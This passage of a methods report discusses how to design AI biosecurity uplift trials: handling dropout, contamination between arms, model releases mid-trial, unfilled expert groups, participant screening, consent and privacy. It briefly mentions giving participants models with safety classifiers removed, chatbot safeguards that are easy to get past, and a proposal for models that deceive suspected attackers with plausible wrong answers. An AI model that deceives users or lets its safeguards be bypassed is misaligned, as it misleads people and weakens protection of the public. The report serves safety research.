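Active Site's main analysis instead counted people who left as failures. This keeps everyone in the sample and preserves the planned mix, but lowers the estimated uplift. In the example, uplift among the experts falls from 5 points to 2.5, and the overall estimate falls to 10.1. The lower overall estimate may be right if attackers would give up as often as volunteers do, but it is too low if attackers are more persistent.

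Unequal losses between the arms are more serious. If 20% of the experts with AI leave and 40% of those without it do, counting the dropouts as failures gives success rates of 52% and 36%. AI then appears to raise the experts' success rate by 16 points, when it actually raises it by five. The overall estimate would be 3.3 points too high even if nobody in the other groups left. Disappointment at being in the control arm could easily cause such a difference in dropout.

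Active Site needed 150 people and aimed for 160, which allowed for a loss of about 6%. But 16% left early or missed too many sessions, although the 128 who met the attendance rule were evenly split between the arms. A trial with several groups needs a separate allowance for each. If recruiters expect half of the experts to leave, they need to enrol 96 to finish with 48. That takes 1,920 registrants if everyone offered a place accepts, and 3,840 if half do.

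A completion bonus can reduce these losses, but it has to be large enough for each group. Active Site's maximum bonus of $2,400 is 57% of a novice's base pay but would be 20% of the $12,000 an expert would earn at $75 an hour. Within each group, both arms should get the same offer, or researchers could mistake the effect of the money for the effect of AI.

### Participants who know each other

Experts in a narrow field often know each other, and asking participants to suggest colleagues brings in even more people who do. If someone in the AI arm passes the AI's advice to a friend in the control arm, the difference between the arms shrinks. In the middle-skill group, AI raises success from 20% to 40%. If a quarter of the control participants got enough second-hand advice to do as well as the AI arm, the control rate would rise to 25% and the measured uplift would fall from 20 points to 15.

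Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested recruiting from dispersed places, keeping the arms in separate rooms or sessions, and blocking AI on participants' laptops. They also proposed a post-trial amnesty for participants who admitted breaking the rules. In Active Site's exit survey, four of the 76 control participants said they had occasionally used AI to help them study, and excluding them didn't change the conclusions. Excluding rule-breakers can still introduce bias, because only people in the control arm can break a ban on AI, and those who do may be the most determined.

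Researchers could also put colleagues in the same arm. This stops colleagues from passing advice between arms but reduces precision, because people from one laboratory tend to get similar results. If 48 experts come in groups of four from 12 laboratories, and the correlation between colleagues' results is 0.1, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.3. The 48 experts then give about as much precision as 37 unrelated ones. Spreading recruitment across more laboratories avoids the problem but makes the search longer.

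### New models during recruitment

The AI system may be out of date before the last group is full. Sixteen weeks of recruitment and eight of laboratory work take almost six months. According to METR, AI companies typically plan to release a model days or a few weeks after they finish training it. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, and participants received one of them, GPT-5, with about two weeks left.

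All the groups should start together, or every start date should include people from each group. If each group started as soon as it filled, the beginners might start in spring with one model and the experts in autumn with a better one. A larger effect among the experts could then come from their training or from the newer model. The comparison between arms within each group would still be valid, but the weighted average across groups would combine the effects of two different models.

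Keeping the same model throughout would also solve this, but researchers need the developer's help, because a model can change without its name changing. One interviewee said the same model had begun refusing more requests while the team was planning its experiment. Paskov and colleagues recommend that developers guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study. But results from a fixed version may describe a model that few people still use. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes that had held back Active Site's participants a year earlier.

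Giving participants each new model as it appears keeps the trial current only if they use it. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through the computer study by Zhang and colleagues, and only 11% of participants used it. Adding a third arm for the new model would split 48 experts into groups of 16 instead of 24.

METR suggests running a large trial about twice a year and using it to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. It also mentions a continuous trial that keeps enrolling people as new models appear. Both are more feasible with novices than with experts. A matched trial every six months would need 48 new experts each time, because people who had already done the tasks would have learned from them.

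### When a group doesn't fill

Suppose recruiters have found only 20 of the 48 experts when the planned recruitment period ends. The table shows how some of their options would affect the overall estimate.

| What the researchers do | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Keep recruiting until they have 48 experts | 6.6 points | None |
| Start with 20 experts and leave 28 places empty | 8.3 points | None |
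| Start with 20 experts and give the 28 places to middle-skill people | 7.9 points | None |
| Leave the places empty and merge the middle- and high-skill groups | 7.4 points | 2.1 points too high |
| Leave the places empty and add 20 expert control results from an earlier trial | 7.4 points | 3 points too high if those experts' success rate was 15 points lower |

Researchers should fix a stopping rule before recruitment starts. It could specify a closing date, a minimum for each group and what happens to unfilled places. Without this rule, researchers who enrol people in waves could look at early results and stop recruiting experts once they liked the estimate. A closing date sacrifices some precision to get a result on a more recent model. Active Site went ahead with 153 participants instead of its target of 160, which did little harm because its trial didn't need separate groups.

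Merging groups is safe only when AI helps them about equally. In the example, treating middle- and high-skill people as one group means using the results of the 80 middle-skill participants to represent the missing experts, who gain much less. The typical error from bias and chance combined is still slightly lower than with 20 experts in a separate group (7.7 points compared with 8.3). But the bias would remain in a larger trial, and readers could no longer apply their own estimate of the share of experts.

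Adding sites gives recruiters more people to draw on without changing the groups. But a second laboratory adds the cost of its own equipment, staff and ethics approval, and METR says most of the cost of such a trial is fixed. Results may also differ between sites for reasons unrelated to skill, so each site should enrol people from every group and assign some people from each group to each arm. If one site enrolled only experts, researchers could not separate the effect of their skill from the effect of the site.

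A shorter task would do more to make experts willing to take part. Two eight-hour days at $75 an hour cost $1,200 per person instead of $12,000, and many scientists could take two days off. But if only the experts did the short task, researchers couldn't combine the experts' results with those of the other groups to estimate uplift on either task. If everyone did the short task and beginners and middle-skill people then continued to the long one, the estimate for all attackers would cover only what people can do in two days.

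Results from earlier trials could fill some gaps. MATS's *Active Site*, a project description from a research fellowship programme, proposes combining the organisation's 2026 data with earlier studies to predict how participants would have done with a different model or task. Researchers would test the predictions on held-back results. Control results are the easiest to reuse because they don't depend on which AI model was current. But the earlier participants weren't randomized alongside the new ones, so any difference in ability, equipment or search engines would look like an effect of AI. The existing laboratory data also come mostly from novices, the easiest group to recruit.

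If none of these options is good enough, researchers can report a range. With twenty experts, the 95% confidence interval for their group would extend about 42 points either side of the estimate, which hardly narrows down the effect. If AI adds between zero and 40 points for experts, as assumed earlier, the average for all attackers lies between 10.4 and 22.4 points before allowing for chance. A developer that would add safeguards above 10 points could act on that range without finding more experts. If its threshold were 15 points, the range wouldn't settle the decision, and recruiting the missing experts might be worth the delay.

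## How should participants be screened and protected?

The best protection in an uplift trial is to limit what participants can do and take away, because security checks rarely identify someone who means harm. If one volunteer in 10,000 means harm, even a fairly accurate check would exclude about 1,000 people who don't for each person it caught who did. Checks can also upset the planned mix of skill groups by removing more experts than beginners. Active Site relied on harmless tasks, supervision and several review boards, and its published entry rules don't include a background check.

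### A risk in the design

Near-threshold participants tell researchers the most, but if one of them wanted to hurt people, practice and AI help would matter more to that person than to most beginners or experts. Stratified recruitment can increase the number of near-threshold participants in a trial. In the earlier 160-person example, matching the sample to the modeled attackers raises the number of middle-skill participants from 24 to 80.

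Participants in a laboratory trial gain skills. By the end of Active Site's trial, 95 of the 153 participants had kept human cells alive over several generations, and nine had completed all three core tasks. They had up to 156 hours in an equipped laboratory and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Hong and colleagues also gave the AI arm models without safety classifiers, the filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Someone working alone at home would struggle to get all of this.

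Publishing the results also carries a risk. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their paper on novices working at a computer creates an "attention hazard", because it tells people with bad intentions that AI could help them. They left out operational detail but published anyway, arguing that secrecy would leave governments and developers unprepared. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio, also concedes that such research carries some risk.

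The main argument for accepting these risks is that nobody has found another way to get the information. METR explains that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work. Without Active Site's trial, developers and governments would have had to rely on benchmarks and expert forecasts, and the forecasts proved too high.

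A trial also adds little to the number of people with laboratory skills. The 95 who succeeded at cell culture are fewer than one for every thousand people who earned biology-related degrees in the United States in 2022. Many people can also use the same chatbots at home. Of the participants with AI in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This suggests that the trial gave them little they couldn't have found elsewhere, although giving no indication of difficulty isn't quite the same as finding it easy.

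This argument is weaker when researchers supply something the public can't get, such as an unreleased model with its safeguards removed. It also assumes that someone will act on the results, as Amazon did when it retrained its model before release. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, and calls for pilots of expert trials to begin now. If a company already intends to apply the strongest safeguards whatever the result, a risky trial is much less useful.

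### How Active Site limited the risk

Active Site's tasks modeled the steps for making a virus, but Hong and colleagues made the tasks biologically unconnected and used different, low-risk materials for each, so participants couldn't combine their products into anything dangerous. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the virus that participants produced doesn't cause disease and can't replicate by itself.

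Harmless materials protect people from accidents and theft, but participants can still learn skills that could be misused. Someone who learns to keep cells alive for a safe experiment can do it for a dangerous one. Researchers could use tasks that have less in common with an attack, but they would then learn less about attackers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that even a closely related benign substitute may not be a perfect simulation.

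All participants completed safety training before starting, and according to Active Site, trained safety officers were present throughout. They could use the AI models only on the study's own devices and during study hours. The researchers logged participants' chats and web use, blocked email and messaging, and forbade them to study the tasks at home.

Active Site needed most of these limits to keep the comparison between the arms fair, and they also reduced what participants could take away. Anyone who wanted to ask an unfiltered model about a weapon would have had to use a monitored laptop. The staff gave no technical instruction, so participants learned only what they could work out from their sources and their own mistakes.

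Future trials could go further by keeping all notebooks and samples on site and closing participants' AI accounts on the last day. Staff could also review the chat logs each day instead of after the trial, when it would be too late to stop anyone. Participants would still remember what they learned, so the choice of tasks matters more than the rules about notebooks.

Computer-only studies avoid the laboratory risk. Scale AI notes that its participants handled no biological materials and would still have had to turn what they learned into real-world action. But such studies provide little evidence about hands-on skill. A trial with several skill groups could give everyone the computer tasks and put only some groups in the laboratory, although researchers could then compare all the groups only on the computer tasks.

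### Who reviews which risk

Ethics boards review studies to protect participants. Advarra, a commercial ethics board, approved Active Site's protocol and every later amendment. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that US law may not require this review for research without federal funding, including many trials that AI companies fund. They advise researchers to seek it anyway, partly to establish that the research is legitimate.

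Ethics approval is weak evidence that a trial is safe for people outside it. Under US federal rules, ethics boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board could therefore approve a trial that is safe for its participants but teaches them, or readers of its results, something dangerous.

Active Site used two other bodies to cover these gaps. A biosafety committee approved the laboratory work, and an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design. The board also assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorized publication.

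Two of the trial's funders had a representative on that board. One was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models under test. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct. Still, a board that decides whether to publish would be easier to trust without funder representatives, because the public can't tell whether a board withheld a result for security reasons or because it was embarrassing.

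*STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body so that readers don't have to take everything on trust. For a stratified trial, the sensitive details might include which combination of training and AI skill produced the largest uplift, since a group planning an attack could use that to choose its members. Researchers could publish results for broad skill groups and give the finer breakdown to the independent body.

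### What security checks can establish

Researchers can choose from several kinds of screening checks, but most were designed for purposes other than assessing whether a volunteer might misuse what they learn.

| Check | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | That candidates are who they claim to be | Reveals nothing about their intentions |
| Background | Criminal record, and whether past jobs and degrees are genuine | Misses anyone planning a first offence |
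| Security clearance | That a government trusts someone with classified information | Few volunteers have one, and a trial can't simply request it |
| Export-control status | Whether researchers need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign national | Concerns nationality and residence, not intent |
| US security risk assessment | Whether the law bars someone from access to listed pathogens and toxins | Covers only people who need that access |

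Identity checks are cheap and worth doing for everyone. They stop people from registering twice, and someone with bad intentions may be less willing to take part under their real name. Checking degrees also helps recruiters put candidates in the right skill group. Zhang and colleagues relied on self-reports to classify their participants as novices.

Amazon asked its registrants about citizenship, age, and military and organisational affiliation. Gupta and colleagues describe vetting them for eligibility, which is much easier to check than intent.

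The US security risk assessment is the closest official equivalent to screening volunteers for trials involving dangerous biology. It is meant to keep listed pathogens and toxins away from people who might intend to misuse them, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments*. The program's *FAQ* describes it as an electronic records check by the FBI. A registered laboratory must first confirm that the person legitimately needs access. New applicants then submit a form and fingerprints, and approval lasts up to three years.

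The law bars "restricted persons", including fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people in the country unlawfully, and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. It also bars some people on mental health grounds, people dishonourably discharged from the military, members of terrorist organisations, and nationals of certain countries who aren't permanent US residents. Officials can also refuse people whom the authorities reasonably suspect of involvement in terrorism.

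Very few applicants fail. The Federal Select Agent Program's report for 2024 lists 4,210 approvals and 18 restricted people, about 0.4% of the total. Between 10 and 30 people a year had been restricted since 2015.

| Reason for restriction in 2024 | People |
|---|---|
| In the United States unlawfully | 7 |
| Conviction | 6 |
| Drug use | 3 |
| Mental health ruling | 1 |
| Indictment | 1 |

None of the 18 was restricted because of links to terrorism. The assessment may still deter people who know they would fail, and employers usually choose applicants carefully before the FBI sees their names. But the figures can't show how many people with bad intentions passed. The government scientist whom US investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters had authorised access to the pathogen through his job.

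An uplift trial with harmless materials couldn't use this assessment, because its participants don't need access to anything on the list. The rules also allow unapproved visitors into areas containing dangerous pathogens if an approved person escorts them continuously and they can't get hold of the pathogens. Active Site's use of supervision and harmless materials is similar. However, it is easier for an escort to stop a visitor from stealing a sample than for a supervisor to stop a participant from learning a technique.

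### When nearly every flag is wrong

If 2,000 people register for a trial and one person in 10,000 is ill-intentioned, the expected number of ill-intentioned registrants is 0.2. A check that catches half of such people but also flags 5% of everyone else would catch 0.1 of them on average and exclude about 100 innocent people.

The chance that a flagged person is ill-intentioned is

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

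where b is the share of registrants who are ill-intentioned, s is the share of them that the check catches, and f is the share of innocent people it flags. Here the answer is about one in 1,000. Someone who passes has about a one in 19,000 chance of being ill-intentioned, compared with one in 10,000 before the check. The table shows what happens to the 2,000 registrants under other assumptions, with the check always catching half of the ill-intentioned.

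| Ill-intentioned share | Innocent people flagged | Caught on average | Innocent people excluded | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.1 | 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1 | 20 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 2 | 1 in 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1 | 100 | 1 in 101 |

The last row uses a higher rate because people with bad intentions may seek out the trial for what it offers. At that rate, an unscreened group of 160 participants would have about a 15% chance of including at least one such person, compared with 1.6% at the lower rate.

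Researchers would never learn s from their own trials, because they would identify almost no ill-intentioned volunteers. They could estimate f by reviewing the people the check flagged, which would also spare many of them from exclusion. If reviewers cleared 90% of the innocent people and kept 80% of the ill-intentioned ones flagged, the check would exclude ten innocent people instead of 100 and catch 0.08 ill-intentioned people instead of 0.1.

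It also makes sense to run the check only on people who have been offered a place. Filling 160 places would then require checking about 168 people and would exclude about eight innocent ones. The participants would be as safe a group as if the researchers had checked all 2,000, and recruiters would collect far less private information.

A check can be worthwhile despite a high rate of false alarms, because losing a temporary job is a much smaller harm than an attack. Suppose taking part would raise an ill-intentioned person's chance of carrying out an attack by one percentage point. Checking everyone offered a place removes about 0.008 such people per trial, so it would prevent about one attack per 12,500 trials. If an attack would kill 100,000 people, the check would save an average of eight lives per trial, which would easily justify turning away eight innocent applicants.

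All of these numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on how much the trial would help an attacker. If a rejected applicant could learn the same things from a public chatbot and an evening class, the check would prevent almost nothing. Researchers should therefore base the strictness of screening on what the trial offers. A written quiz with a public model needs little more than an identity check, while weeks of laboratory practice with an unreleased, unfiltered model would justify a records check and a human review.

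### How screening changes the sample

Most screening checks probably remove a larger share of some skill groups than others, which changes the mix of participants as well as slowing recruitment. Many experienced researchers in the United States are foreign nationals, so a citizenship rule could remove far more experts than beginners. People with long careers also have more jobs, addresses and foreign contacts for an investigator to question.

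Suppose the same 2,000 registrants, with the same mix of skill as in earlier examples, face a citizenship rule with these invented pass rates.

| Skill group | Registrants | Pass rate | Remaining | Places to fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,600 | 95% | 1,520 | 32 |
| Middle | 300 | 80% | 240 | 80 |
| High | 100 | 50% | 50 | 48 |

The rule excludes half of the experts, even though the overall pass rate is 90.5%. If everyone offered a place accepted, recruiters would still have just enough people to fill the trial. If only half of the experts accepted, the largest trial that matched the attacker profile would have 83 people, compared with 166 without the rule.

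Recruiters could replace the experts who fail screening by advertising for longer, but those who pass might still differ from those who don't. Suppose AI adds three percentage points for experts who are citizens and seven for those who aren't, perhaps because it helps more with instructions in a second language. The average among all the experts is five points, but if only citizens pass, the average in the screened group would be three. With experts making up 30% of the modeled attackers, the overall estimate would fall from 11.9 points to 11.3. Reweighting couldn't correct this, because the sample would include no experts who aren't citizens.

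*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people with security clearances are unrepresentative, so requiring a clearance would skew the sample. Excluding everyone with a criminal record would also make the volunteers less like the modeled attackers, some of whom may have convictions. That drawback is acceptable for the sake of safety if researchers acknowledge it.

Trials should report pass rates separately for each skill group, along with the number of people who registered, were offered a place, refused the check, failed it and passed it. Researchers should count refusals separately from failures because someone who withdraws to protect their privacy hasn't failed the check, and a group with many refusals could be just as unrepresentative as one with many failures. They could also compare the skill test scores and AI experience of people who passed and people who didn't. A large difference would show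 that the check had changed the makeup of the group as well as its size.

### Fair selection

The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics that shaped the US rules on human research, is based on respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Justice requires researchers to choose participants for reasons related to the research question, not simply because they are easy to reach or pressure. Stratified recruitment fits this principle well because the skill groups come from the research question. Most existing trials use convenience samples, which are harder to defend.

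Some recruitment channels can pressure people even when participation is officially voluntary. Gupta and colleagues recruited partly through professors, whose students might worry that refusing would count against them. Most participants in the written part of Zhang and colleagues' study were hourly staff, who may find it hard to refuse their employer. To reduce this pressure, professors and managers can pass on an advertisement without learning who responds.

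Researchers have little choice but to exclude foreign nationals with whom the law forbids them to share a model. Excluding all foreigners to save paperwork is much less fair, particularly when the trial pays thousands of dollars. Applying the official list of restricted persons would also be hard to justify for harmless laboratory work, since an old fraud conviction is weak evidence that someone would misuse cell culture.

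Candidates who fail a check should be told why, unless the reason must be kept secret, and should have a quick way to challenge the decision. Applicants to the Federal Select Agent Program can appeal within 180 days but remain restricted while they wait. Four people appealed in 2024 and none succeeded. In an eight-week trial, someone outside the recruitment team would need to decide appeals within days.

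### Consent when the purpose is sensitive

Participants can't give informed consent to an uplift trial if they think it is an ordinary study of AI and learning. They need to know that researchers are testing whether AI could help people misuse science, that AI companies or governments may use the results, and that staff will record what they type. Researchers can keep the exact tasks secret until the trial begins, so that nobody studies for them. The Belmont Report accepts incomplete disclosure if the research requires it, the researchers disclose any risk that is more than minimal, and they plan to tell participants afterwards what was withheld.

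Explaining the purpose may change who volunteers. Some experts will refuse to take part in weapons research, and others will join because they want to prevent attacks. Researchers can measure this effect by recording how many people in each skill group withdraw after reading the consent form, but they can't avoid it by keeping the purpose vague.

Everyone in Active Site's trial gave written consent, and its recruitment materials said that people could withdraw and still be paid for the time they had spent. A bonus for finishing still gives participants a reason to stay when they would rather leave, and it could tempt someone to hide a spill or an injury. Researchers can reduce this pressure by paying part of the bonus at each milestone and promising that reporting an accident will never cost anyone money.

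Some proposed safeguards would be especially hard to test with proper consent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model might deter attackers better by giving plausible but wrong answers than by refusing. To test this, researchers would have to deceive participants about the advice, and wrong advice could hurt someone in a laboratory. It would be safer to start with a written task and fully explain the deception afterwards.

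If a trial helped an attacker, the public would bear most of the harm, and there is no practical way to get their consent. That is a good reason to have a separate board review the risk to outsiders, even when every participant has given informed consent.

### Distress from playing an attacker

Some participants may find it upsetting to spend hours planning how to kill people, especially if they have lived through violence. Amazon's participants wrote their plans in the first person as an extremist or a smuggler, which could make the experience more vivid. Active Site's participants worked on separate laboratory tasks and didn't have to imagine an attack.

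Published measures of how participants felt don't settle how serious this problem is. Hong and colleagues used a standard workload questionnaire and found similar levels of frustration and effort in both arms. Zhang and colleagues found that AI access raised the share of written responses showing frustration by 38.6 percentage points. But participants can be frustrated by a difficult task or a long-winded chatbot without being distressed by the task's subject.

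Recruiters should describe the role in plain terms before anyone accepts it, and participants should be able to stop without giving a reason or losing pay. A short conversation at the end and another a few weeks later would help identify anyone still troubled.

Researchers could test whether a persona is necessary by randomly giving one to half of the people in each arm. If plans with and without personas got similar scores, future trials could leave out the persona and describe the attacker's goal and budget in neutral language.

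### Privacy of screening data

Researchers can collect more private data during recruitment than during the trial itself. Amazon's researchers asked everyone who registered for details such as citizenship and military affiliation before deciding who qualified, so they collected these details even from people they turned away. Researchers can avoid much of this by asking only about skill and availability at registration, and asking sensitive questions only when they offer someone a place.

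Different people should run the checks and analyse the results. The research team needs to know only whether someone passed. Once any appeal is over, the screening staff can delete the documents and keep a count of passes and failures for each skill group, without names.

The trial's records also need protection. Together, they list people with partial training in dangerous science and note where each one got stuck, so an extremist group could use them to find recruits. Amazon's first-person attack plans could also ruin an innocent participant's reputation if someone leaked them without context.

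Active Site gave participants random codes and pseudonyms so that the staff who judged the samples wouldn't know who had produced them. Coded data can still identify people, because someone must hold the key to the codes and chat logs can contain personal details. Researchers from RAND and SecureBio later studied the trial's transcripts and notebooks, so consent forms should say who may use such records and for how long.

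Publishing results for a small skill group can reveal who was in it, even without names. If a trial at one university reports that none of its four virologists succeeded with AI, their colleagues may be able to work out who the four were. Researchers can publish results under broader labels and give the exact figures to an independent reviewer.

Participants should also know when staff would report something to the police. In a trial with personas, writing about killing people is part of the task, so searching the logs for threats would produce many false alarms. A better trigger would be conduct outside the task, such as trying to remove materials or asking about a real target that isn't in the instructions.

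### Recruiting on ideology or grievance

Motive is one of the largest differences between volunteers and attackers. A quota for people with extremist views or a serious grievance would narrow that difference, but it would also make researchers more likely to give practice and AI help to someone who intends harm, which screening is meant to prevent. If one in 100 of these recruits were ill-intentioned instead of one in 10,000, a trial of 160 would include 1.6 such people on average without screening. With the check described earlier, the 160 who passed would still include about 0.85 on average.

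The quota would also be unfair. Most people with extreme opinions never attack anyone, but recruiters would treat them as stand-ins for terrorists because of what they believe. Consent would be awkward too, because researchers would have to either tell participants why they were chosen or withhold information that many of them would consider essential.

Selecting participants by ideology has doubtful scientific benefit. No published uplift trial shows that ideology changes how much AI helps someone of a given skill. Ideology might make people more persistent, but researchers could study persistence without asking about politics, by giving candidates a long, tedious and harmless problem and recording how long they keep trying. This test wouldn't reproduce an attacker's commitment, but it avoids recruiting people because they might share it.
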